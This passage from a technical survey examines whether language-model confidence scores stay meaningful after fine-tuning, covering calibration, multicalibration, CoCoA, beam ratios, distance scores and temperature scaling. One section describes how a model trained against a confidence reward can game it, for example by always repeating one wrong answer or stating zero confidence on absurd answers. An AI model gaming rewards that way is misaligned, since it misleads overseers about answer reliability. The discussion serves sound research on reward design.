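| What happens when the document is added | What uncertainty should do |
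|---|---|
| The answer stays the same and the document supports it | Fall |
| The answer stays the same and the document contradicts it | Rise |
| A wrong answer becomes right | Fall |
| A right answer becomes wrong | Rise |
| The answer stays the same and the document is irrelevant | Stay about the same |

For example, a model asked to name Manchester United's stadium might say "Wembley" on its own and "Old Trafford" after reading a document about the club. Its uncertainty should be lower the second time. None of the existing scores tested obeyed all five rules, and the scores broke three of the rules in most cases.

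Soudani and colleagues' two rules for changed answers apply fairly well to fine-tuning. If training turns wrong answers into right ones, confidence in the answers should go up. I would apply this to averages rather than to each question, because the rules follow from the principle that a wrong answer should always have higher uncertainty than a right one, which only a perfect score could satisfy.

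Unchanged answers are a harder case, because fine-tuning supplies no document to check them against. Confidence can justifiably change even when quality doesn't, so requiring it to stay the same would be too strict. For example, a base model may give a correct date with a probability of 0.4, then give the same date with a probability of 0.9 after training on relevant material. The rise is justified if the model has learned the date. Such learning may also explain some of the output pairs in *Confident in a Confidence Score* whose confidence order flipped without a change in quality.

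We need many answers to tell whether a change in confidence was justified. If the fine-tuned model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of a thousand answers and about 900 are right, that confidence is appropriate, however far it is from the original model's.

Average log probability responds somewhat to changes in output quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* followed pairs of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B on question answering. When the quality order of a pair reversed from one epoch to the next, the confidence order also reversed in about 73% of cases, compared with about 20% when the quality order stayed the same. A robust metric would need to keep this responsiveness while reducing how often the confidence order reverses when the quality order doesn't.

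### Stable order and a stable threshold

After fine-tuning, a confidence score should still be able to rank better answers above worse ones, as measured by AUROC or PRR. The order itself should change as fine-tuning changes the quality of the answers. Preserving this ranking ability is enough for a team that reviews a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers each day, but not for software that uses a fixed threshold.

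Suppose a company sends an answer straight to the user if its confidence is above 0.8. It chose this threshold before fine-tuning, when 90 of the 100 answers above it were right. After fine-tuning, the model is more confident in general, and 160 answers are above the threshold:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with confidence above 0.8 | 100 | 160 |
| Right | 90 | 112 |
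| Wrong | 10 | 48 |
| Error rate | 10% | 30% |

The error rate has tripled, and nearly five times as many wrong answers reach users. But the ranking of answers by confidence may be unchanged. The original 100 answers may still be at the top, with sharpening having raised another 60 above the confidence threshold, 22 of them right and 38 wrong. In that case, AUROC and PRR would be the same as before, and a company that monitored only these measures would not detect the change.

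If the order is intact, some higher threshold will bring the error rate back to 10%, but finding it requires labelled answers from the tuned model. Rescaling the scores doesn't remove this need. *Confident in a Confidence Score* sets the lowest score in the test set to 0% and the highest to 100% to show users an estimated chance that an answer is right. This makes the numbers easier to read, but it uses no information about which answers are right, so an answer shown as 80% may be right much more or less often than that.

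A stable threshold is a more demanding requirement than a good ranking of answers, in that each score has to keep its meaning after fine-tuning. It does not guarantee a good ranking, since a metric that gives every answer the same score can be perfectly calibrated. A metric for general use needs both a stable threshold and a good ranking.

### The same meaning near to and far from the training data

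A confidence score of 0.8 should mean the same thing for a question that resembles the fine-tuning data as for one that doesn't. The two natural ways to make this requirement precise usually conflict.

One property is independence given quality, which means that an answer's similarity to the training data affects its score only through whether the answer is right. Right answers near the training data should have the same distribution of scores as right answers far from it, and the same should hold for wrong answers. The alternative is calibration at each level of similarity: answers with a score of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time, whether they are near the training data or far from it.

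To see the conflict, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly near its training data and 50 of 100 far from it, and its confidence score is either high or low. In both groups, 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers get the high score, so the score satisfies independence exactly.

| | High score: right | High score: wrong | Share right | Low score: right | Low score: wrong | Share right |
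|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 64 | 4 | 94% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Far | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Answers with the high score are correct 94% of the time near the training data and 80% of the time far from it. For answers with the low score, the rates are 50% and 20%. Assigning one fixed confidence value to each score therefore can't be calibrated in both groups.

This isn't a peculiarity of the example. Let m₁ be the average score of right answers and m₀ the average score of wrong ones. Independence makes both the same near and far. If the score is calibrated within a group, its average there equals the group's accuracy a, so

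a = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀

which rearranges to

a × (1 − m₁) = (1 − a) × m₀

Only one value of a can satisfy this equation unless m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0. So either the score is perfect, or the model is equally accurate near and far.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this result for groups of people. They were responding to a dispute over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics complained that its errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, while others answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. They showed that a score can meet both standards only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. Their theorem also applies here because it requires only equal averages, a weaker condition than independence. They also proved an approximate version,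 so tolerating small deviations does not help much.

For confidence scores, calibration at each level of similarity seems a better target than independence. Models are often more accurate on familiar questions, and independence would discard information that users should have when deciding whether to trust an answer. In the table, a user who saw the same high score in both cases would not know that the unfamiliar answer was more than three times as likely to be wrong (20% against 6%).

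Calibration within many groups at once is called multicalibration. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models. They point out that a score can be perfectly calibrated overall while being too high for citations of mathematical papers and too low for the capitals of US states, because the two errors cancel. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring, for every score p and every group g in a chosen list,

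share of right answers among those in group g with score p = p

The groups may overlap, so one question can count as mathematical, difficult and far from the training data. The basic algorithm rounds the scores to a grid and finds the combination of score and group with the largest squared gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the combination. It shifts those scores by the gap and repeats until no large gap remains. Suppose answers scored 0.8 are right 90% of the time near the training data and 60% of the time far from it, with twice as many near as far. The score is calibrated overall, but the algorithm would move the near answers to 0.9 and the far ones to 0.6.

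Detommaso and colleagues tested an improved version of multicalibration on P(True) scores from four models released in 2022 and 2023. The average squared gap fell from 0.178 to 0.019 on ethics exam questions and from 0.126 to 0.009 on law. A simple rescaling that ignored groups achieved most of this gain, reaching 0.021 on ethics and 0.010 on law. Multicalibration outperformed this rescaling in all 16 subjects, but usually by a small margin.

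The guarantee is also weakest for small groups. The permitted squared error in a group is a constant divided by the group's share of the data, so a group with 1% of the questions may have a hundred times the squared error allowed for the whole set. Fine-tuning makes the guarantee most necessary for questions far from the training data, which are often rare in a company's test set. The guarantee covers only prompts that resemble the labelled ones, and further fine-tuning changes the answers that were labelled.

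Wang and Holmes's definition of calibration for graded quality also works with any grouping of the inputs, so inputs could be grouped by their similarity to the training data for translation too.

### A floor as well as a small drop

A small drop in AUROC after fine-tuning is not enough to make a score good, because a score that was useless beforehand can't get much worse. A score whose AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.78 is still preferable to one whose AUROC falls from 0.56 to 0.55, despite the larger drop.

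Robustness should therefore include a floor. Write F for the stated range of fine-tunings, R(f) for the score's ranking ability after fine-tuning f, and R(0) for its ranking ability before. A score is robust over F, with floor r and permitted drop d, if

min over f in F of R(f) ≥ max(r, R(0) − d)

With a floor of 0.70 and a permitted drop of 0.15, the first score passes and the second fails. This definition does not come from published work, but results in *Confident in a Confidence Score* illustrate why both parts matter. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B raised the AUROC of average log probability, used to detect right answers on TruthfulQA, from 0.399 to 0.517. This score would pass a rule that limited only the drop, although it is barely better than chance.

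The minimum matters because averages can hide failures. Across six models and three tasks, fine-tuning raised the PRR of average log probability in 13 of 18 cases, and the average change was a gain of 0.07. But on arithmetic, PRR fell for four of the six models, by as much as 0.473.

The study's headline count of 112 falls and 104 rises in PRR is harder to interpret because the study did not reverse the sign of entropy and other uncertainty scores. For these scores, a fall in PRR means better ranking.

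The choice of starting point also matters. The study warns that a base model's outputs may not be attempts at the task, so its confidence in them may mean little. When the study compared the last epoch with the base model, 43 of 112 falls in PRR were statistically significant, but only 2 of 110 were when it compared the last epoch with the first. When R(0) is doubtful, the floor is the more trustworthy part of the definition.

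For a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, at least a target share of the answers scoring above it must be correct under every fine-tuning f in F. The share of all answers that score above the threshold also needs a minimum, because a metric that never scores an answer above 0.8 would meet the first requirement trivially. If the metric has to work far from the training data, both requirements should hold for every group of questions as well as every fine-tuning.

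### Labels, access and computing cost

A metric is of little use to a team that cannot afford to run it. Labels are often the largest expense. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, one needs roughly

1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 860

labelled answers above the threshold. Checking ten separate groups to the same precision takes about 8,600. If a company fine-tunes its model every month, it pays this price every month, unless the metric keeps its meaning without new labels.

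Users also need access to the information a metric depends on. Average log probability and entropy require token probabilities, which a company that rents a model may not get. It can still sample several answers or ask the model how confident it is. Measuring similarity to the training data requires the fine-tuning examples, which an outside user rarely has. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model requires keeping the base model available. This takes little extra storage with LoRA, where the original weights stay fixed, but full fine-tuning means storing a second model.

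Consistency scores take computing time. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and used a model to judge which of them matched. They limited their comparison of further models to 200 questions per task because of the computing required. Sixteen samples may be acceptable for a medical question but far too many for autocomplete. Anyone who claims a metric is robust should therefore state how many labels, what access to the model and how much computing the claim assumes.

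### Resistance to being trained against

Fine-tuning can change a confidence score as a side effect, but it can also target the score directly if developers use it as a reward or to select data. For instance, if they reward agreement between samples, a model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer to a question, even if that answer is wrong.

This can happen without anyone deciding to train on confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers use confidence scores to filter data and choose training examples, and that the next model learns the confident errors in synthetic data. In the threshold example, a filter that kept every answer above 0.8 would keep 160 training examples, 48 of them wrong. Training on the wrong answers would raise their probability, so the next filter would be even more likely to keep them.

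Monitoring a second score helps only if it uses different information. Average log probability and average entropy are both calculated from the same token probabilities, and in *Confident in a Confidence Score* their PRR changed by almost equal amounts. On question answering with BART, for example, the changes were 0.626 and 0.638 after allowing for the opposite signs. Training that inflates one of these scores will probably distort the other.

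How well a confidence score resists gaming also depends on the reward used in training. Suppose a model states a confidence c in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. If the reward is c itself, the model does best by always stating 1. If the reward is 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score, stating 1 gives an average reward of 0.60, while honestly stating 0.6 gives 0.76. However, the model can still get a perfect 1 by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Adding a point for each right answer removes this incentive, because the honest attempt then averages 1.36 while the absurd answer still gets 1. A robust metric needs this kind of protection only if it feeds back into training, including through data selection.

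### Where the requirements conflict

No metric can fully satisfy all of these requirements. Widening the range F can lower the minimum but never raise it, and by the swap argument, the minimum over all fine-tunings is at or below chance. Pulling a score towards the base model's confidence makes it steadier but slower to respond when the model learns something. Calibration in more groups needs more labels, and a second source of evidence that is hard to train against takes more compute to run.

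The right compromise depends on how the metric is used. A team that reviews the lowest-scoring answers doesn't need a stable threshold, so it can avoid most of the labeling. Software that acts on a fixed threshold needs that threshold to stay reliable, and its owner would do better to accept a metric that works for only a narrow range of fine-tunings than to risk the error rate tripling unnoticed.

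| Requirement | Basis | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A stated range of fine-tunings | The swap argument, and a related theorem by Garg and colleagues | A wider range lowers the worst result |
| Response to real change | Adapted from the rules of Soudani and colleagues for retrieved documents | Stability, if one achieves it by holding the score near its old value |
| Stable order and a stable threshold | Standard measures of ranking and calibration; the extension to fine-tuning is by argument | A stable threshold usually needs new labels |
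| The same meaning near and far | Multicalibration, as used by Detommaso and colleagues | Independence given quality, by the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues; the cost of labels for each group |
| A floor and a small drop in the worst case | Argument | A wide range of fine-tunings |
| Affordable labels, access and computing | Argument | Calibration in many groups, and scores based on many samples |
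| Resistance to being trained against | Argument, with support from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense | Low cost, and the use of the score to select training data |

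## New scores that discount influences other than quality

A score that kept working after fine-tuning without any new labels would be the cheapest solution to the problem, and there is a reasonable argument that someone could build one. We already know several things besides quality that can move a confidence score, such as sharpening, the length of the output and its closeness to the training data. If we can measure an influence, a better formula can cancel it. Suppose that after fine-tuning

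score = quality signal + a + b × influence

and that fine-tuning changes only a and b. The constant a raises every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Estimating b and subtracting b × influence then leaves the quality signal. A team could repeat this after every fine-tuning at little cost, because it would not need to know which answers are right.

*Position* (2026) rejects this approach, arguing that such methods try to extract a signal from models that were not trained to express uncertainty. It recommends that developers change the training instead. This objection is too broad, since token probabilities often rank outputs well above chance without such training.

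### Combining probability with agreement

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply two uncertainties, one from token probabilities and one from disagreement among samples. They do so because a model may give two wordings of the same answer very different probabilities. The calculation has four steps:

1. Generate the answer that the user will see and compute its uncertainty u_info from the token probabilities, for example as the average log probability with the sign reversed.
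2. Sample M further answers to the same question.
3. Use a smaller model to rate the similarity g_i between the user's answer and each sample, from 0 to 1.
4. Average the dissimilarities and multiply:

u_cons = (1/M) × Σ_i (1 − g_i)

CoCoA = u_info × u_cons

If u_info is 0.4 and four samples have similarities of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.3, then u_cons is 0.2 and CoCoA is 0.08. CoCoA is an uncertainty score, so a low value means high confidence. It compares each sample only with the answer the user will see, whereas semantic entropy describes the whole set of samples. Comparing all the samples with one another worked less well.

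The experiments used the base versions of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adding agreement to average log probability raised PRR for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.381 to 0.454 on question answering and from 0.386 to 0.481 on translation. Vashurin and colleagues call the choice of multiplication heuristic, but it ranked outputs better than addition did. It also has an advantage for fine-tuning. Suppose sharpening halves u_info for every answer and leaves u_cons alone:

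| | u_info | u_cons | Product | Sum | Product after halving u_info | Sum after halving u_info |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 1.20 | 0.100 | 0.70 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

The product ranks B as the more uncertain answer both times, while the sum reverses the order. A common factor therefore can't change CoCoA's ranking, but it does change the values, so a fixed threshold fails.

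Real sharpening affects some answers more than others, and CoCoA is less protected against this. In the earlier refund example, training made the routine words more probable but left the probability of the wrong number of days at 0.3. If the similarity measure treats sentences with different numbers as completely different, u_cons is 0.7 before and after training. But u_info falls from 0.44 to 0.13, so CoCoA falls from 0.31 to 0.09 even though the answer is still wrong. A general similarity measure may rate two such sentences as nearly identical, which would make CoCoA even lower.

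The opposite failure occurs when samples lose their variety. If every sample matches the answer, u_cons is zero and so is CoCoA, whatever the token probabilities are. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning made the wording of written explanations less varied and changed the models' confidence without improving calibration. The study did not test CoCoA, but less varied wording is a reason to expect agreement between samples to be less informative.

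Results from Goloburda and colleagues fit this expectation. When five tuned models answered clear questions with one right answer, each of CoCoA's three versions had a PRR only 0.012 to 0.024 higher than the probability score it contains. In the question-answering tests on base models, the gain was 0.034 to 0.094. The two studies used different questions and stopped the PRR curve at different points, so the comparison is only suggestive.

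CoCoA has no natural scale either. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) turns it into a confidence between 0 and 1 by normalising its values over the dataset and subtracting the result from 1. The same answer can therefore get a different confidence when it is normalised with a different set of answers.

### The shape of the output distribution

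CoCoA also struggles when a question has several right answers. In Goloburda and colleagues' experiment, its PRR fell from about 0.6 on questions with one right answer to about 0.4 on those with several. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, try to discount this influence directly. They use beam search, a decoding method that keeps many of the most probable partial outputs at each step and returns a list of complete outputs, called beams. Their first score divides the probability of the top beam by that of the k-th:

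beam ratio = P(top beam) / P(k-th beam)

Suppose a model gives four equally good translations a probability of 0.2 each, and the tenth candidate has 0.01. The top probability of 0.2 suggests that the model is unsure, but the beam ratio, which divides the top probability by that of the kth candidate, is 20 when k is 10. The ratio is only 1 when k is 2, so the choice of k matters a great deal. Flores and colleagues choose k on a validation set with reference answers, so the method needs labelled data. They found that translation and summarisation generally need a larger k than question answering. If fine-tuning leaves fewer likely outputs, the best k may change.

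Their second score, tail thinness, rescales the probabilities of the top 100 beams to sum to 1 and adds up their squares:

tail thinness = p_1² + p_2² + … + p_100²

The score is 1 if a single output has all the probability, 0.25 if four outputs share it equally, and 0.01 if all 100 do. So a model that splits its probability equally among four good translations still gets a lower confidence score than if it put it all on one, but a much higher score than if it spread it equally over all 100 outputs.

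A beam ratio withstands one kind of sharpening by construction. Recall question A, with one close rival, and question B, with six more distant ones, whose top probabilities changed order when the logits doubled. With k = 2:

| | Top probability | Top probability after doubling | Beam ratio | Beam ratio after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.73 | 0.88 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Question B | 0.55 | 0.90 | 7.4 | 54.6 |

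The sum used to turn logits into probabilities cancels in the ratio, so doubling the logits squares the ratio and preserves the order. In longer outputs, each step has its own sum, so the cancellation is only partial. But the ratio ranks B above A even before sharpening. If the original probabilities were well calibrated, this ranking is wrong both before and after sharpening, because the ratio ignores the number of rivals. Since sharpening squares the ratio, a threshold of 5 would also reject A before sharpening and accept it afterwards.

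Flores and colleagues tested both scores on BART and Flan-T5 after fine-tuning, but not before. One of the two had the strongest correlation with quality on six of nine datasets for BART and four of nine for Flan-T5. The starting model made a large difference. On German–English translation, the beam ratio had a correlation of 0.653 for BART, the highest of nine scores, but 0.209 for Flan-T5, the seventh highest. Flores and colleagues report only the absolute values of the correlations, which would hide a score that ranked worse outputs above better ones.

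Tuning also changes the shape of the distribution differently from task to task. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that instruction tuning lowered token-level uncertainty for nearly all models and tasks. A measure of entropy over the whole output space fell on mathematics, coding and sentence completion, but could rise in open-ended generation. A single correction for sharpening would therefore not suit every task.

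Some formulas discount only the probability that a model puts on irrelevant tokens. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You’re Wrong*, ask a model to judge its own answer and compute a normalised confidence from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". One natural way to normalise is

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If a base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, with the rest on words such as "Well", the confidence in "Yes" is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. Tuning that teaches the format may raise these probabilities to 0.72 and 0.24, which leaves the confidence at 0.75. The score therefore discounts the influence of format, but it still changes if tuning shifts the balance between the two answers. Xie and colleagues conclude from theory that supervised fine-tuning yields well-calibrated confidence. This is plausible when the data show how often each answer is right, but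 less so when the model memorises single targets. A similar score based on answer letters did badly in some of the tuned models that Moore and colleagues studied. They also found three small tuned models that did much worse than most others on nearly every score, a problem that choosing a different score from that set would not have fixed.

### CoCoA and beam ratios before and after fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* tested both scores on the same models before and after supervised fine-tuning. The table below gives the change in PRR from the base model to the tuned one, using the version of CoCoA based on average log probability. The study did not reverse the sign of some uncertainty scores, including CoCoA, so the table corrects CoCoA's sign. Its figures are approximate because reversing a ranking doesn't exactly reverse its PRR.

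| Model and task | Average log probability | CoCoA | Beam ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, translation | +0.209 | +0.200 | +0.194 |
| Flan-T5, translation | +0.335 | +0.197 | +0.282 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | +0.092 | +0.071 | +0.076 |
| Gemma 2 9B, translation | −0.098 | −0.101 | −0.181 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, translation | +0.155 | +0.290 | +0.077 |
| BART, question answering | +0.626 | +0.653 | +0.616 |
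| Flan-T5, question answering | +0.128 | +0.163 | +0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, question answering | +0.081 | +0.089 | +0.260 |
| Gemma 2 9B, question answering | +0.105 | +0.094 | +0.087 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, question answering | +0.126 | +0.123 | +0.123 |

CoCoA and the beam ratio behave much like average log probability. On average, PRR rose by 0.18 for average log probability and CoCoA and by 0.15 for the beam ratio, but it fell for all three with Gemma 2 9B on translation. The rises are weak evidence in the scores' favor because the base model is a doubtful starting point. Llama was already answering questions by the first epoch, and between then and the last epoch its PRR fell by 0.115 for average log probability, 0.158 for CoCoA and 0.334 for the beam ratio. These figures vary a good deal between runs, but they provide no evidence that either new formula protects the ranking.

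The table omits arithmetic because its starting values look like an artefact. For Gemma 2 9B and Qwen, the PRR of every score before fine-tuning had a magnitude of exactly 0.500. Twelve different scores are unlikely to agree so closely, so this is probably a default value used when PRR is meaningless, such as when a model gets every answer wrong. With the signs corrected, the PRR of all twelve scores for BART fell by between 0.467 and 0.475, which is consistent with a drop from this default to almost zero. The large falls on arithmetic mentioned earlier are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning harms ranking.

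On TruthfulQA, neither score had a high AUROC across all six models after tuning. CoCoA's sign-corrected AUROC was 0.793 for BART but between 0.451 and 0.527 for the other five. The beam ratio's AUROC was 0.713 for Flan-T5 and at most 0.560 for the others. If the minimum acceptable AUROC were 0.70, each score would pass for only one model.

### Distance from the training data

Token probabilities are a poor guide to how familiar an input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found that a model trained to summarise one set of news articles had a higher average log probability on a different set. A distance-aware score therefore measures familiarity separately from token probability.

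The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance. Write h for the model's activations on a new input, μ for their average over the training inputs, and S for their covariance, which records how widely the training inputs vary in each direction. Then

distance = √( (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ) )

With a single activation, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the new input and the training average. It works well if the training inputs form one cluster. Suppose instead that half lie around −5 and half around +5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 5.1. An input at 0 has a distance of zero, although no training example is near it, while a typical training input at 5 has a distance of about 1. *Rainproof* (2022) makes this objection to using Mahalanobis distance in text generation, where it found several clusters.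 Similarity to the nearest training example, the measure in *Confident in a Confidence Score*, avoids the problem.

Distance requires only the training inputs, not labels, and sharpening doesn't affect it unless the activations change. But it ignores the output. A right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same distance, and if fine-tuning replaced every right answer with a wrong one, the score might not change. It also can't distinguish training on good examples from training on bad ones. Distance therefore works better as a second input to a confidence score than as a replacement for one.

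Fine-tuning changes the activations too, so a team has to recompute μ and S, and an old distance threshold may no longer mean the same thing. Tests such as the one with news articles vary the inputs to a fixed model, but testing robustness to fine-tuning would require running the same inputs through a series of tuned models.

### Removing a trend by regression

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, remove the influence of length from an existing score. They first show that averaging over tokens doesn't do this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the uncertainty of the whole output's probability rises with length, as one would expect, but average log probability and average entropy overcorrect and make longer outputs look more certain. The remedy is to fit a straight line to the uncertainty u of many outputs,

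predicted u = α × length + β

and to use the residual, u minus predicted u, as the new score. An output counts as uncertain only if it is more uncertain than is usual for its length. They report consistent improvements across translation, summarisation and arithmetic, all with base models.

The same method could remove the influence of similarity to the training data. In this invented example, three answers have a similarity of 0.8 and three have 0.3:

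| Answer | Similarity | Right? | Confidence | Residual | Residual plus expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.8 | No | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.3 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.3 | No | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| F | 0.3 | No | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.03 |

The average confidence is 0.85 near the training data and 0.35 far from it, so the fitted line is 0.05 + 1.0 × similarity. Subtracting this line from the confidences and ranking the answers by the residuals corrects one error in the original ranking, which put the wrong answer C above the right answer D.

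If fine-tuning adds a + b × similarity to every score, for any constants a and b, this correction removes exactly that amount when the line is refitted to the new scores, which requires no labels. The residuals stay the same, so their order is unchanged and a fixed threshold still divides them the same way.

### How much of the trend to remove

In the example, the residuals also introduce a new error by ranking the wrong answer E above the right answer B. This happens because subtracting the whole trend removes the information that the model is right more often near its training data (two times out of three, compared with one out of three farther away). AUROC is 0.89 for both the original confidences and the residuals.

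Vashurin and colleagues meet this objection in the case of length. They found that translation quality hardly depended on length, so there they subtract the whole trend. In arithmetic, longer solutions were less often right, and in summarisation, longer summaries were slightly better. For these tasks they fit a second line to quality and put that trend back:

corrected uncertainty = u − predicted u − predicted quality

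For a confidence score, one adds the predicted quality instead. The last column of the table does this by adding an expected accuracy of 0.67 near the training data and 0.33 far from it. Every right answer now ranks above every wrong one, and the average score in each group equals its accuracy. (The example uses the same six answers to fit the line and to test it, which no real evaluation should do.)

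The second line requires labels, which undermines the argument for a formula that needs none. Unlabelled outputs are enough to measure how confidence varies with similarity, but not how much of that variation is justified. The justified part is also likely to change after fine-tuning, which is often meant to make the model better at questions like those in the training data. Suppose tuning raises accuracy on product questions from 50% to 80%, and average confidence on them from 0.5 to 0.8, while other questions stay at 50% and 0.5. The rise in confidence is fully justified by the rise in accuracy. A refitted line would remove it, and product answers would again look no more reliable than the others. Even independence given quality would allow a higher average score in the more accurate group.

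The correction may help only a little, because confidence and similarity were weakly associated in BART and Flan-T5. The direction of the association also varied, so a slope fitted to one task could make another task's scores worse.

Subtracting a trend without using labels is reasonable when good evidence shows that quality doesn't depend on the influence, as with length in translation. For similarity to the training data, a team needs labelled answers from the tuned model, though fewer than it would need to check a strict threshold. If accuracy were 80% near the training data and 50% far from it, 200 labelled answers from each group would let the team estimate the gap to within about nine percentage points, with 95% confidence.

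## Recalibrating after each fine-tuning, with labels or against the base model

A team that has to label some of the tuned model's answers anyway may not need a confidence score that is robust to fine-tuning. It can keep its old score, let fine-tuning distort the values, and fit a new correction afterwards. This recalibration does not change the model's outputs. Only the fitting procedure has to be reliable, and it has to be practical to repeat after every fine-tuning.

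### Temperature scaling

The most common correction has a single parameter, the temperature τ. If z_i is the model's logit for option i, temperature scaling divides every logit by τ before turning the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the options, and a temperature below 1 concentrates it. Neither changes which option is most probable. To choose the temperature τ, one minimises the average negative log probability of the right option over a set of labelled questions.

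Suppose a tuned model answers 200 labelled two-option questions. It has a confidence of 0.95 in 100 of its answers, of which 81 are right, and 0.80 in the other 100, of which 67 are right.

| Temperature | Confidence in the first 100 (81 right) | Confidence in the other 100 (67 right) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.573 |

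The loss is lowest at a temperature of about 2, which brings both confidences to within a percentage point of the accuracy. Fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss and causes sharpening, but fitting a temperature adjusts only one number, so it can't memorise the answers. The temperature is still rather uncertain with 200 labels. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.8, so the corrected confidence for the first group could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.87.

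In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested temperature scaling on a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. If one temperature works across all tasks, a team can fit it on tasks with plenty of labels and reuse it where labels are hard to get. Kadavath and colleagues describe this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

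The formula for the best possible result of RLHF shows when this would happen. Training multiplies each old probability by exp(reward / β), so dividing the new logits by τ recovers the old probabilities only if

reward / β = (τ − 1) × log(old probability) + constant

A temperature can undo the effect of fine-tuning only if the reward rises linearly with the log probability that the model already gave each answer. If raters prefer an answer for its style, no temperature can remove that preference.

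Later results are less encouraging about using one temperature everywhere. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on one question-answering dataset and applied it to others. ECE was 0.089 higher on average than when the temperature was fitted on the dataset being tested. They attribute this to differences in accuracy, because a temperature that suits a dataset on which the model is usually right leaves it overconfident on a harder one.

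A single temperature can also correct confidence in only one direction. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 80% of the time and those with 0.60 are right 70% of the time, the first value is too high and the second too low, but a temperature above 1 lowers both. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) makes a similar objection and recommends Venn–Abers predictors instead. These fit a non-decreasing curve from score to accuracy twice, once with the new answer labelled right and once with it labelled wrong, and give both resulting probabilities.

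Temperature scaling also works on stated confidence, provided it is a number. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its probabilities, even after temperature scaling. But when confidence is expressed in words, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models still used expressions of certainty more often than expressions of doubt at the maximum sampling temperature. The study also found that a reward model from OpenAssistant gave plain answers an average reward of 4.0, confident phrasing 0.8 and hedged phrasing −1.9. A model trained on such rewards would probably learn to avoid hedging at any temperature.

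### A temperature for each token

Most tokens in a long answer are routine, and fine-tuning may have distorted the few that carry the facts much more than the rest. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, therefore predict a separate temperature for every token. They add one small network layer, which reads the model's final activations at position t and computes a number a_t. The corrected logits are

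new logits = old logits × exp(a_t)

If a_t is −0.69, the logits are halved, as with a temperature of 2. The ranking of possible next tokens at that position never changes.

The layer learns from ordinary instruction data. Where the model's most probable token matches the token in the target text, training raises its probability as usual. Where the two differ, training pushes the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary towards equality. ECE for Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, was 0.125 with this combined loss and 0.226 with the usual loss alone.

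Xie and colleagues fitted their corrections on general instructions answered by GPT-4 and measured ECE on MMLU, trivia questions (TriviaQA) and TruthfulQA:

| Chat model and test | No correction | One temperature | A temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
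| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

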